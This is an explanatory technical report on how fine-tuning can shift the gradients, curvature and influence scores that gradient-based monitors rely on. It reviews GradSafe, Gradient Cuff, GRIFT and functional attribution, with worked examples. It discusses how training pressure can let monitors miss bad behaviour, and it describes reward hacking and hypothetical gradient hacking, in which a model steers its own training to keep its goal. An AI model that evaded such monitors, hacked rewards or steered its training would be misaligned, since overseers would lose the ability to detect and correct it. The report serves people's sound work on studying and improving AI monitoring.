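# Can fine-tuning reshape a model's local loss landscape to evade gradient-based monitors?

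## What a gradient-based monitor measures and how training can press on it

In AI safety, a monitor is a program that scores what an AI model does and flags outputs that look harmful or dishonest. The simplest monitors read the text the model writes. Activation monitors read the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. Gradient-based monitors compute how the model's weights would have to change to make a given output more likely, then turn that result into a score. They use the same kind of calculation as training, but without changing the weights.

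Developers usually fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further, typically on a smaller and more specialised dataset, to change how it behaves. A gradient-based monitor's readings depend on the model's weights, which fine-tuning changes, so a monitor that separated good outputs from bad ones before fine-tuning may stop doing so afterwards.

This has become a practical worry because laboratories already run monitors built on model internals. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet think them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic also used such a tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural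 Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, it turned up cases where the model's activations showed signs of recognising a test that its text never mentioned. The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to catch reward hacking in real time, as Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes. (Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading.)

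Part of the push comes from models' written reasoning becoming less informative. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute warns more generally in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

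All of these laboratory tools read activations, which can look normal while the bad behaviour continues. This known weakness accounts for much of the appeal of the gradient-based monitors discussed below, which come from university groups. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents its method as a "decorrelated detection signal" for this reason. The argument only works if gradients still reveal the bad behaviour when activations do not.

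### Loss, gradient and curvature in a model with two weights

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Computing an output from an input is called the forward pass, and the intermediate results are called activations. To train the network, developers choose a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the target. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the target text, so more probable text has a lower loss.

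The backward pass starts from the loss and applies the chain rule back through the formula. For each weight, it computes the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight moved slightly. These rates together form the parameter gradient. Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient.

A model with two weights is enough to see all of this. Let

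f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

with input x = 1, target 2 and loss L = ½(f − 2)². Set both weights to 1. In the forward pass, the first weight gives the activation w₁x = 1 and the second turns it into the output f = 1. The loss is ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5. The backward pass then gives

∂L/∂w₁ = (f − 2) · w₂ · x = −1

∂L/∂w₂ = (f − 2) · w₁ · x = −1

so the parameter gradient is (−1, −1), with length √2, or about 1.41. Both entries are negative because raising either weight brings the output closer to 2.

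Continuing the backward pass to the input gives ∂L/∂x = (f − 2) · w₂ · w₁ = −1. This is the input gradient, which measures how the loss responds to changes in the input while the weights stay fixed. It is easy to confuse with the parameter gradient, especially in this example, where every entry of the parameter gradient is also −1. Most research on misleading gradients concerns input gradients, including the work on gradient masking, where a gradient no longer shows how the loss changes over a small but finite step. Most of the monitors in this report use parameter gradients, so those results do not automatically apply to them.

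The gradient describes slope. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the slope itself changes as the weights move. For the toy model its diagonal entries are w₂² and w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 2w₁w₂ − 2. At w = (1, 1) that makes 1, 1 and 0, which is the identity matrix. Together, the slope and the curvature approximate the local loss landscape, meaning the loss as a function of the weights close to the current point:

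L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient, H is the Hessian and d is a small step. For d = (0.1, 0.1), the approximation gives 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.31. The exact value, computed from an output of 1.21, is 0.312.

An identity Hessian means that the loss curves equally in every direction. That changes as training goes on. Gradient descent from (1, 1) raises both weights together until their product is 2:

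| Weights | Output | Loss | Length of gradient | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 and 1 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 | 0.312 | 1.23 | 1.63 and 0.79 |
| (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 and 0 |

The eigenvalues are the curvatures along the Hessian's own axes. In the last row, the eigenvalue 4 belongs to the direction that raises both weights at once, which is sharp because the output changes quickly along it. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. This direction is flat because the weights' product, and therefore the loss, hardly changes along it. Keenan and colleagues point out that the Hessians of real networks are not invertible, which means that some eigenvalues are zero and these networks have flat directions too. Even in the toy model, different weights can produce the same output with a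 different gradient, as (2, ½) and (1, 1) do.

### What the designer of a monitor has to choose

The gradient computed for an answer depends on the loss, the target, and the weights it is taken with respect to. The monitor's designer has to choose all three, along with a way to reduce millions of gradient values to a score. Each choice affects what fine-tuning can disturb.

The gradient depends on the target. If the toy model stays at (1, 1) and the target changes from 2 to 0, the gradient flips to (1, 1). If the target is the model's own output, 1, the gradient is zero. (For a language model, it would be zero only if the model gave its answer a probability of exactly one.) Keenan and colleagues use the model's own prediction as the target because they have no correct labels when the monitor is running, and because they want to measure what the model did rather than what it should have done.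 GRIFT, the method in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), computes the loss of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, given the prompt.

A gradient over all of a model's weights is unwieldy and, Wang and colleagues argue, mostly redundant. They use only the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before. They insert adapters, small sets of extra weights, into these layers and compute the gradient for the adapters alone, while the model's own weights stay frozen. This reduces the computation GRIFT needs, but it also limits the measurement to a small part of the network, selected by its activations. If a developer repeats the layer selection after fine-tuning, the monitor may measure different layers, and its old and new scores would then not be comparable.

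The last choice is the summary, and there are four common ones:

- **Size.** The length of the gradient, 1.41 in the toy model at (1, 1).
- **Direction.** Where the gradient points, whatever its length. Wang and colleagues compress the adapter gradient with a random projection and then scale it to length one, which throws the size away.
- **Influence.** A product of two examples' gradients, weighted by the inverse of the Hessian, which estimates how far the model handles both examples with the same weights. With an identity Hessian, it is (up to a sign convention) the ordinary dot product. For the toy example with target 2 and the same example with target 0, that product is −2: any small step that helps with one hurts with the other. Keenan and colleagues use a score of this kind to compare a new input with a set of trusted ones.
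- **Curvature.** The Hessian's eigenvalues, or some cheaper estimate of them.

A change in one of these summaries may not show up in the others. Between the first two rows of the table, the gradient shrinks by 13 per cent but keeps the same direction, so a monitor with a fixed threshold on size would register the change and a monitor of direction would not. Influence can shift even when both gradients stay the same, because the Hessian between them has changed. The influence calculation also divides by curvature, so it gives the most weight to flat directions, where the outputs change least.

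*Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2020) made an early case for using gradients rather than activations. Its example is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, trained only on images of the digit 0. Given a 5, it reproduces the curved edges at the top and bottom but not the straight strokes in the middle. The paper argues that activations capture how much of the input matches what the network has learned, while gradients capture the update it would need to accommodate the rest. Gradients also have a direction and are available at every layer. An unfamiliar input should require a larger update than a familiar one. This idea is sensible, but familiarity depends on the current weights, so fine-tuning changes which inputs are familiar.

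### Three kinds of pressure

How training moves a monitor's score depends a good deal on whether, and how, the score enters the training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, have a formula that makes the difference plain. They wrote it for probes on activations, but the algebra holds for any differentiable score. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model produces output y for prompt x, and let s(y) be the monitor's score for that output. Suppose that training penalises the average score. That average is a sum of π(y|x) · s(y) over all outputs, and both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two terms:

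∇ E[s] = E[ s · ∇ log π(y|x) ] + E[ ∇s ]

The log π term makes the model produce high-scoring outputs less often, while the ∇s term changes the score of a given output without changing its text.

Under **direct pressure**, the score is part of the training loss, and both terms are active. Training can lower the score by making the behaviour rarer, which is what the developers want, or by altering the internals so that the same behaviour scores lower. Nothing in the loss rewards the first over the second. A gradient-based score is computed from a derivative, so its own gradient, ∇s, involves the Hessian H. For example, if the score is half the squared length of the gradient g, then ∇s = Hg. Direct pressure on a gradient therefore depends on the curvature at that point.

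Under **selection pressure**, the score is used only as a plain number to pick or reward samples. This removes ∇s and leaves only the term that changes which outputs appear. Wang and colleagues use GRIFT this way to help choose which of the model's sampled answers to keep, then fine-tune on those. This puts less pressure on the monitor than training through ∇s, but Fel and colleagues caution that the monitor still doesn't stay fixed, because the activations it depends on shift with every update, and that training can still teach a model to evade it.

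One proposed remedy is to compute the score on a frozen copy of the original model. But a gradient-based monitor is usually meant to show how the current weights produced the text, and the frozen copy only shows how the original weights would process it.

**Incidental pressure.** Training can change a monitor's readings without ever referring to the monitor. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow domain biases a language model's activations so strongly that the domain can be inferred from them, even though no one intended to change the activations. The finding gives no figure for gradients, but the table above shows why training must change them too. A monitor that flags every gradient longer than 1 would flag the toy example at the start of training and pass it at the end, without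 anyone having trained against the monitor.

When gradient descent succeeds on an example, it drives that example's gradient towards zero. If the fine-tuning data teach a bad habit, the habit becomes more common and its gradients get smaller. This is a problem for monitors that treat gradient size as a measure of abnormality.

The model doesn't have to be hiding anything in any of these cases. Researchers often call the result obfuscation, meaning a change in internal signals that makes a monitor miss a behaviour that is still there. Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention" because obfuscation suggests an intent to conceal, and they "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation". The older term is fine as long as it isn't taken to imply intent.

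Intent would also matter in the hypothetical case of gradient hacking, where a model acts to steer its own gradients. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described this in the 2019 post *Gradient hacking*. For instance, a model might arrange to fail badly if its goal changed, so that training would preserve the goal. The main reply, Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), argues that gradient descent adjusts every weight at once according to its own effect on the loss, including the weights that do the steering, so no part of the network can protect itself from these updates. Conjecture, an AI company, limited this argument to supervised learning on fixed data. It left reinforcement learning open because a model's outputs there influence what it trains on next. A 2026 post, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, adds some indirect evidence for the supervised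 case. Researchers with full control of the optimiser and the data have tried to make models resist fine-tuning, but several hundred further training steps consistently undid their work.

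## Monitors that read the gradient of a single prompt or answer

Some gradient-based monitors check one prompt or answer at a time. They run a backward pass on the text and compare its gradient with a standard fixed in advance, such as a size threshold or the average gradient of known bad examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's gradients but not this standard. How much that weakens the monitor depends on which property of the gradient the monitor uses.

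### Gradient size as a sign of unfamiliar input

Work on image models came first. Kwon and colleagues argued that unfamiliar images require larger model updates. While training their autoencoder on normal images, they added a loss term that encourages each gradient to point the same way as the average of earlier ones. Their detector, GradCon, rates an image as more abnormal the further its gradient points from that average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the gradient term alone reached an average AUROC of 0.661, against 0.564 for the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. GradCon depends on the alignment created during training, and nothing would preserve that alignment if developers later fine-tuned the model without the extra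 term.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, needed no special training. Their score, GradNorm, takes an ordinary image classifier and measures the size of the gradient that would push its prediction towards a uniform one, with equal probability on every class. For the last layer the calculation is short. Let h be the activations entering the layer, p the predicted probabilities and C the number of classes. The gradient for the weight connecting activation i to class k is hᵢ(pₖ − 1/C), and adding up the absolute values gives

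GradNorm = Σᵢ|hᵢ| · Σₖ|pₖ − 1/C|

The score is the size of the activations times the distance of the prediction from uniform. Take two classes and h = (1, 2), and compare the uniform target with the more obvious choice, the class the model itself thinks most likely:

| Prediction | Gradient size, uniform target | Gradient size, model's top class as target |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), confident | 2.4 | 0.6 |
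| (0.6, 0.4), unsure | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Whether a familiar input has a large or small gradient depends on the target used to compute the loss. Huang and colleagues saw the same reversal in a real network. Familiar images had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones when the target was uniform, but smaller gradients when the target was the top class, because training had already lowered the loss on such images.

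GradNorm reached an average AUROC of 0.863 on a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against 0.827 for the best rival score. But the formula suggests an awkward question, which Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, went on to ask: is the gradient doing anything? They kept only the factor that depends on the prediction, which takes no backward pass at all. On small image datasets it scored 0.935, and GradNorm scored 0.906. *GAIA* (2023) reports a worse result for GradNorm on a network trained on CIFAR-10, 0.714, where simply using the highest predicted probability gave 0.895. (GAIA's own method drops weight gradients and measures how the output responds to the network's internal activations.)

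At the last layer, gradient size gives no information beyond what a forward pass provides. A fixed threshold on it relies on the model's confidence staying the same. Fine-tuning that made a classifier more confident about everything would tend to raise GradNorm for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the old threshold would let more unfamiliar ones through.

### GradSafe and the fixed reference direction

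Monitors for language models mostly use the gradient's direction and discard its size. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the direction to detect jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to produce content it has been trained to refuse. GradSafe scores the prompt before the model writes anything.

The method pairs the prompt with the one-word reply "Sure" and computes the parameter gradient of the loss on that reply. After a harmful request, a chat model with refusal training should give "Sure" a low probability, and raising that probability would mean undoing some of that training. Xie and colleagues conjecture that this takes similar changes to the same weights for every harmful request. With a harmless prompt there is no refusal to undo, so the gradient should look different.

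The set-up needs only four reference prompts. Two are harmful (one asks for fake news) and two are harmless (one asks how to make a cake).

1. Compute the gradient for each prompt paired with "Sure".
2. Cut every gradient matrix into its rows and columns. For Llama-2 7B, the chat model in the experiments, this makes about 2.5 million slices.
3. In each slice i, average the gradients of the two harmful prompts. This is the reference, rᵢ.
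4. Measure how closely each prompt's gradient gᵢ lines up with the reference, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.
5. Keep the slices where the harmful prompts' average similarity exceeds the harmless prompts' average by more than 1.

About 12 per cent of the rows and 3.5 per cent of the columns pass. A new prompt x then gets the score

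S(x) = average over the kept slices of cos(gᵢ(x), rᵢ)

and GradSafe flags it if the score is above 0.25.

The selection rule is stricter than it looks. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a gap above 1 means that the harmless prompts' gradients have negative similarity to the reference on average. But the harmful prompts score higher partly because the reference is the average of their own gradients. Even two gradients of equal length at right angles would each have a similarity of 0.71 with their average. The choice of harmful prompts also affects the results more than the choice of harmless ones. When Xie and colleagues drew two prompts at random from a pool of ten, the results varied about twenty times as much for harmful prompts as for harmless ones.

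The GradSafe paper tests its method on ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts, and on XSTest, which has 450 short prompts, including harmless ones with alarming words. The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged).

| Detector | ToxicChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, asked whether the prompt is safe | 0.373 | 0.672 |
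| Llama Guard, a Llama-2 model fine-tuned as a detector | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4, asked whether the prompt is safe | 0.604 | 0.921 |
| GradSafe on Llama-2 | 0.707 | 0.900 |

Xie and colleagues mainly measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, and GradSafe scored 0.755 and 0.936. These are good results for a method that uses four example prompts and no training, although the language models in the comparison are now old.

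In the small experiment most relevant to fine-tuning, Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on the pretrained Llama-2, before Meta had trained it to chat and to refuse. AUPRC on XSTest was 0.574, compared with 0.936 for the chat model and about 0.44 for guessing. The signal came from the safety training, so further training could presumably weaken it. Fine-tuning on data that erodes refusals is the obvious candidate.

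GradSafe relies on two assumptions that fine-tuning could break, namely that the gradients of harmful prompts still align with the stored reference and that the selected slices are still the ones where harmful and harmless prompts differ. For example, if a chat model is fine-tuned to answer only in French, "Sure" becomes an unlikely opening for any reply, and part of each gradient now reflects the language of the reply. Recomputing the reference and the slices would correct some of this, but it would not restore a pattern that fine-tuning had removed.

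### How well the reference travels

Later work on GradSafe gives some idea of how robust the reference direction is, though mostly by changing the inputs or swapping the model rather than by fine-tuning it. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) applied the same score to whole conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. It slid a window over the user's messages, scored each window and took the highest score. With a three-message window, the detector separated 537 human-written jailbreak conversations from harmless synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.98. When 2,000 real conversations replaced the synthetic ones, the AUROC fell to 0.76, and a threshold set on the synthetic data flagged more than 90 per cent of the real harmless conversations.

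The model's weights were the same in both tests. The synthetic conversations were short and bland, while the real ones were longer, which gives a maximum over windows more chances to cross the threshold. A change in users' messages can therefore cause a jump in false alarms that a developer might attribute to a recent fine-tune. When Sheta and colleagues applied the detector to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size from another developer, separation was close to random.

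Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, call GradSafe's single threshold brittle because small shifts in calibration can greatly change the false-alarm rate. To improve on it, they compute a second gradient for the reply "Sorry" and flag a prompt only if both scores are high. This cut false alarms on XSTest from 7.1 to 3.3 per cent, but on ToxicChat they rose from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. The rate still depends on the model. In a separate comparison on ToxicChat, the method flagged 7.4 per cent of harmless prompts with Llama-2 and 13.8 per cent with Qwen3-8B.

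*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to relying on the gradient's direction. Its detector, GradCoo, rescales the gradient within each component of the network and drops the signs, so it compares only which weights have large gradients. For each component, it multiplies the new prompt's gradient by a harmful reference to get u and by a harmless reference to get s, then averages u/(u + s) over the components. AUPRC rose to 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest.

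Restoring the gradients' signs cut the XSTest figure to 0.575, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that gradient direction is misleading. That conclusion is shaky because u and s can nearly cancel when the gradients are signed. The ratio can then take almost any value, so the formula may be at fault. GradSafe also keeps the signs, yet it scores 0.936 on the same data. GradCoo could survive a fine-tune that reverses some gradients, but only if the same weights still respond to harmful prompts. It gave no significant benefit on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion weights or fewer.

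### Gradient Cuff and the slope of refusal

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) also looks for jailbreaks, but it uses a different gradient, which measures how the model's tendency to refuse changes with the input. It estimates this gradient without a backward pass, so strictly it is not a gradient-based monitor, but it depends just as much on the local loss landscape.

The program samples ten answers to the prompt and counts those that contain a stock refusal phrase. The refusal loss f is the share of answers that do not. If f is below 0.5, Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt straight away. Otherwise it shifts the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's words) by a small random vector, samples ten more answers, and repeats this for ten random vectors:

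g = Σⱼ [f(e + μuⱼ) − f(e)] / μ · uⱼ

Here e is the embeddings, uⱼ is a random vector and μ = 0.02 is the step size. When g has a large norm, small changes to the prompt change how often the model refuses. Hu and colleagues found large norms more often with jailbreaks than with ordinary prompts, and they chose a threshold that would reject at most 5 per cent of harmless prompts.

The slope step is worth the up to 110 sampled answers it needs per prompt. It raised the share of jailbreaks detected from 70 to 88 per cent on Llama-2 7B, and from 30 to 74 per cent on Vicuna-7B, which is also fine-tuned from Llama-2. However, part of the score probably reflects inconsistent refusals rather than slope. One extra refusal in ten answers changes f by 0.1, which becomes 5 after dividing by μ. If a model refuses a prompt only some of the time, chance alone will produce differences of this size, even where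 the true refusal rate is flat.

Gradient Cuff relies on the model still refusing harmful prompts at least occasionally, and in familiar words. If fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, f = 1 at every nearby point and the slope is zero, as when a model answers a harmless question. The lower detection rate on Vicuna fits this, but Hu and colleagues used different jailbreak prompts for the two models, so fine-tuning is not the only possible cause.

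### GRIFT and clusters that have to stay apart

GRIFT, the reward-hacking detector from Wang and colleagues, collects many answers from the current model and clusters their gradients, without storing a reference direction.

For each answer, GRIFT takes the gradient for the adapters in its five chosen layers and compresses it to 1,024 numbers, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. It then scales the result to length one to get the answer's "fingerprint". Discarding the length seems to lose little information, because on maths problems early in training, the average gradient length was 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for honest answers.

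K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then splits the fingerprints into two groups by finding two centres that keep each fingerprint close to its nearest one. The algorithm doesn't know what the groups mean. To find out, a judge reads the 16 answers nearest each centre, and the group with the higher share of honest answers becomes the non-hacking group. Wang and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.3 as the judge, in place of a human expert. With d₋ as the squared distance from an answer's fingerprint to the hacking centre and d₊ as the squared distance to the other, the score is

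S = exp(−d₋) / (exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋))

An answer with d₋ = 0.3 and d₊ = 0.9 scores 0.65. Anything above 0.5 is closer to the hacking centre. (The paper's introduction describes high scores as a sign of honest work, but the formula gives the opposite.)

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3 or 4 billion weights on tasks with a built-in loophole. In the maths and code tasks, the prompt leaked a hint to the answer. They counted a correct answer as a hack if the model got the problem wrong when they replaced the hint with a false one. In AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles, the model could guess, and GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

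They compared GRIFT with a text monitor, a larger Qwen model that read the chain of thought, and with TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short at various points and checks how often the model can already give the rewarded answer. The F1 scores, in per cent, were roughly these:

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (AR-LSAT) | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Code | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Maths, first three checkpoints | 67 to 77 | at most 53 | at most 43 |

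GRIFT's lead over the text monitor is large, but the monitor was weak. Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B, or the 32-billion-weight version for code, and say it is not an upper bound on what a text monitor can do. On AR-LSAT, the correct labels came from GPT-5 reading the same text, so GRIFT's 80 per cent measures agreement with a better text monitor and cannot show that gradients reveal something the text does not. The maths and code results are stronger evidence because their labels come from changing the hint.

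Even there, the groups are far from pure. On code, GPT-5.3 judged that nearly all the sampled answers in the non-hacking group were honest, but by the false-hint test the honest share was 55 to 59 per cent. The judge still picked the right group, since the honest share in the hacking group was below 10 per cent. GRIFT is also too slow to suit live monitoring as well as it suits auditing training data. Wang and colleagues report an average of 2.8 minutes per answer, down from 10.2 with adapters in every layer.

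GRIFT is refitted at each checkpoint, so its reference cannot go stale as GradSafe's can. But it works only if hacks and honest answers keep forming two separate groups, both large enough for K-means to find. Wang and colleagues' training runs show two ways this can fail, even though nothing in those runs rewarded the model for changing its GRIFT score.

On maths, the model had learned to hack 92 per cent of the time by step 20. K-means tends to produce groups of similar size, so it no longer isolated the few honest answers, and F1 dropped from 0.67 at step 15 to 0.16. The 0.16 probably reflects how well GRIFT picks out honest answers, because flagging every answer as a hack would have given an F1 of 0.96 for hacks. Wang and colleagues argue that detection matters most early on, before hacking takes over. That is reasonable for a developer who watches a run from the start, but someone who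 receives a finished model cannot tell from the two groups alone whether hacking has taken over.

On AR-LSAT, F1 declined more gently, from 83 per cent at step 10 to 77 per cent at step 25. The fingerprints formed roughly two groups at step 10, but a third had appeared by step 25. Allowing for more groups in advance is not an easy fix, because on maths at step 10 the K-means score fell from 0.75 with two groups to 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four.

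## Monitors that read influence and curvature

GradSafe and GRIFT compare a gradient with a stored direction or a cluster centre. An influence-based monitor compares a new output with examples whose processing the developer trusts, and estimates how much the model uses the same weights for both. It computes both gradients on the current model, so fine-tuning can't leave one of them out of date. The comparison still works only if the model processes the trusted examples normally and abnormal behaviour depends on different weights, and fine-tuning can change both of these conditions.

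Some researchers also use the curvature of the loss on its own, as a sign that a model has memorised its training data.

### The influence function, term by term

Influence functions come from statistics, where they estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more. Let w* be the trained weights, at a minimum of the total training loss L, and let H be the Hessian of L at w*. Let g and g′ be the gradients of the losses on two examples, also at w*.

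Now let the second example count for 1 + ε instead of 1. The minimum moves by some small step d, and at the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero. The original loss contributes about Hd to that gradient, and the extra weight contributes about εg′. Setting Hd + εg′ = 0 gives d = −εH⁻¹g′. This step changes the first example's loss by g·d, so per unit of ε the change is

influence = −g · H⁻¹ · g′

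Reading the expression from right to left, g′ is the push the second example gives the weights, H⁻¹ turns that push into a movement, and g turns the movement into a change in the first example's loss. A given push moves the weights farther along flat directions than along sharp ones. If the result is negative, more training on the second example would lower the loss on the first.

Suppose there are only two directions, the sharper with curvature 4, and both examples have a gradient of 2 along it and 0.2 along the flatter one. In an ordinary dot product, the flatter direction would contribute 1 per cent. Its contribution to the influence depends on its curvature:

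| Curvature of the flatter direction | Influence | Influence with damping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.4 | −0.84 |
| 0.001 | −41 | −0.84 |
| 0 | undefined | −0.84 |

The last column uses damping, the usual remedy, which adds a constant γ (here 1) to every curvature before the division. The result is stable but depends on γ. With γ = 0.1, the bottom row would be −1.38.

Large networks have many directions like the one in the bottom row. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems: some curvatures are negative, training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and damping changes what the formula estimates, so it no longer gives the effect of removing an example and retraining. Fine-tuning adds to these problems by moving the weights away from any minimum of the original training loss.

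The size of the Hessian is the other obstacle. A single weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC, a popular approximation, replaces that part with two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, one from the activations entering the layer and the other from the gradients on its output side. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, uses a damped and corrected version called EK-FAC because the exact calculation is infeasible. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) saves computation by storing the training examples' gradients for reuse. These gradients are specific to one set of weights, so a monitor that relied on them would have to recompute them after every fine-tune.

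Even a good approximation may pick up something other than what the investigator wants. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models twice, with and without the sentences that show a grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern or fact. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent did. The best result for facts was 35 per cent. For reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") it was 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search found relevant sentences every time.

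Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself", and sentences about Paris alone could support a fact about Paris and France. A high influence score is therefore evidence that two examples share weights, though perhaps because of a superficial similarity rather than a shared way of reasoning. This could make a bad output look normal in a monitor because it shares a topic or phrase with a trusted one.

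### Sampling weights around the trained model

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence without inverting the Hessian. The method records each example's loss on many slightly altered copies of the model. If two examples' losses tend to rise and fall together, the examples probably depend on the same weights.

The altered weights w come from a probability distribution around w*:

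p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²)

The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps them close to w*. To draw samples, the program starts at w* and repeatedly takes a noisy training step of size ε:

w ← w − ½ε[β∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

The noise keeps the weights wandering around the low-loss region near w*.

This procedure is closely related to the influence function. A small displacement d changes the two losses by about g·d and g′·d. If the loss is roughly quadratic near w*, the sampled displacements have covariance (βH + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The covariance of the two losses is then

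Cov ≈ g · (βH + γI)⁻¹ · g′

which is the damped influence function with its sign reversed. The quadratic approximation is doubtful for real networks, but the covariance is well defined without it. A developer can also compute it at any checkpoint, including halfway through a fine-tune.

Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous way yet to choose β and γ, although both help define what the sampling method measures. Another weakness is that the distance |w − w*| depends on how the weights are scaled. In tests that retrained image classifiers on random subsets of their data, the sampling method predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse on a small fine-tuned language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling in that setting.

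Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, tested whether the losses of unrelated tasks vary independently. They trained a two-layer transformer to do addition and division modulo 97. Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem clustered tightly around zero, while those between problems from the same task were much larger. This fits with the model using separate mechanisms for the two tasks. However, the tasks also had separate input vocabularies, so some of the weights would have been separate anyway, and Adam and colleagues did not establish how the network solves either task.

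### Comparing an output with trusted examples

Keenan and colleagues' method, which they call functional attribution, uses these correlated losses to detect abnormal processing. If the loss on a new output doesn't vary with the losses on any trusted examples, the model probably produced that output by a different process from the one it uses on those examples.

The developer needs a set of trusted examples, but no training data and no examples of bad behaviour. For the trusted set, correct outputs are not enough: the model must also have produced them by normal means. The procedure then runs as follows:

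1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set, which drives the noisy training steps, and a reference set for the comparison.
2. Run the unaltered model on every reference example and every new input, and store its own answers as the targets.
3. Take noisy steps from w*, using the gradient of the loss on the sampling set.
4. After each step, compute the loss on every stored answer. This gives each example a "trace", a list of its losses under the altered weights.
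5. Correlate the new example's trace with each reference trace, and average the results.

A low average marks the output as suspicious. Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance because the losses of abnormal examples tend to vary more, which can dominate the covariance. For image classifiers, they also try averaging within each class and keeping the highest class average, since a normal picture of a dog need only resemble other dogs. Another variant, concordance, lowers the score when two traces differ in their average or spread, even if they rise and fall together.

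The reference set can be small. On one image classifier, 50 examples were enough for the class-based score to reach an AUROC of 0.988. Contamination matters more than size. When 5 per cent of the reference examples contained the abnormality the monitor was meant to find, the AUROC of the class-based score fell from 0.997 to 0.878, and that of the plain average fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Contamination with a different abnormality made almost no difference.

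After fine-tuning, a developer can easily recompute the traces with the new weights. But if fine-tuning has changed how the model processes the trusted examples, the monitor will treat the changed processing as normal. The developer would have to recheck the trusted set by some means other than the monitor.

The method's computing time limits where it is practical. With 1,000 steps on one H100 graphics processor, Keenan and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per example for a language model with 2 billion weights and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion. The detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. These times come from processing 939 examples in one run. A prompt that arrived alone would presumably need more time or storage, because the program would have to repeat the noisy steps or store every altered set of weights. Keenan and colleagues suggest running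 a faster activation monitor first and using this method only on the cases it flags as suspicious.

*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) uses influence in a related way. Its measure is large when the model could fit a text only by changing predictions it makes consistently on ordinary code.

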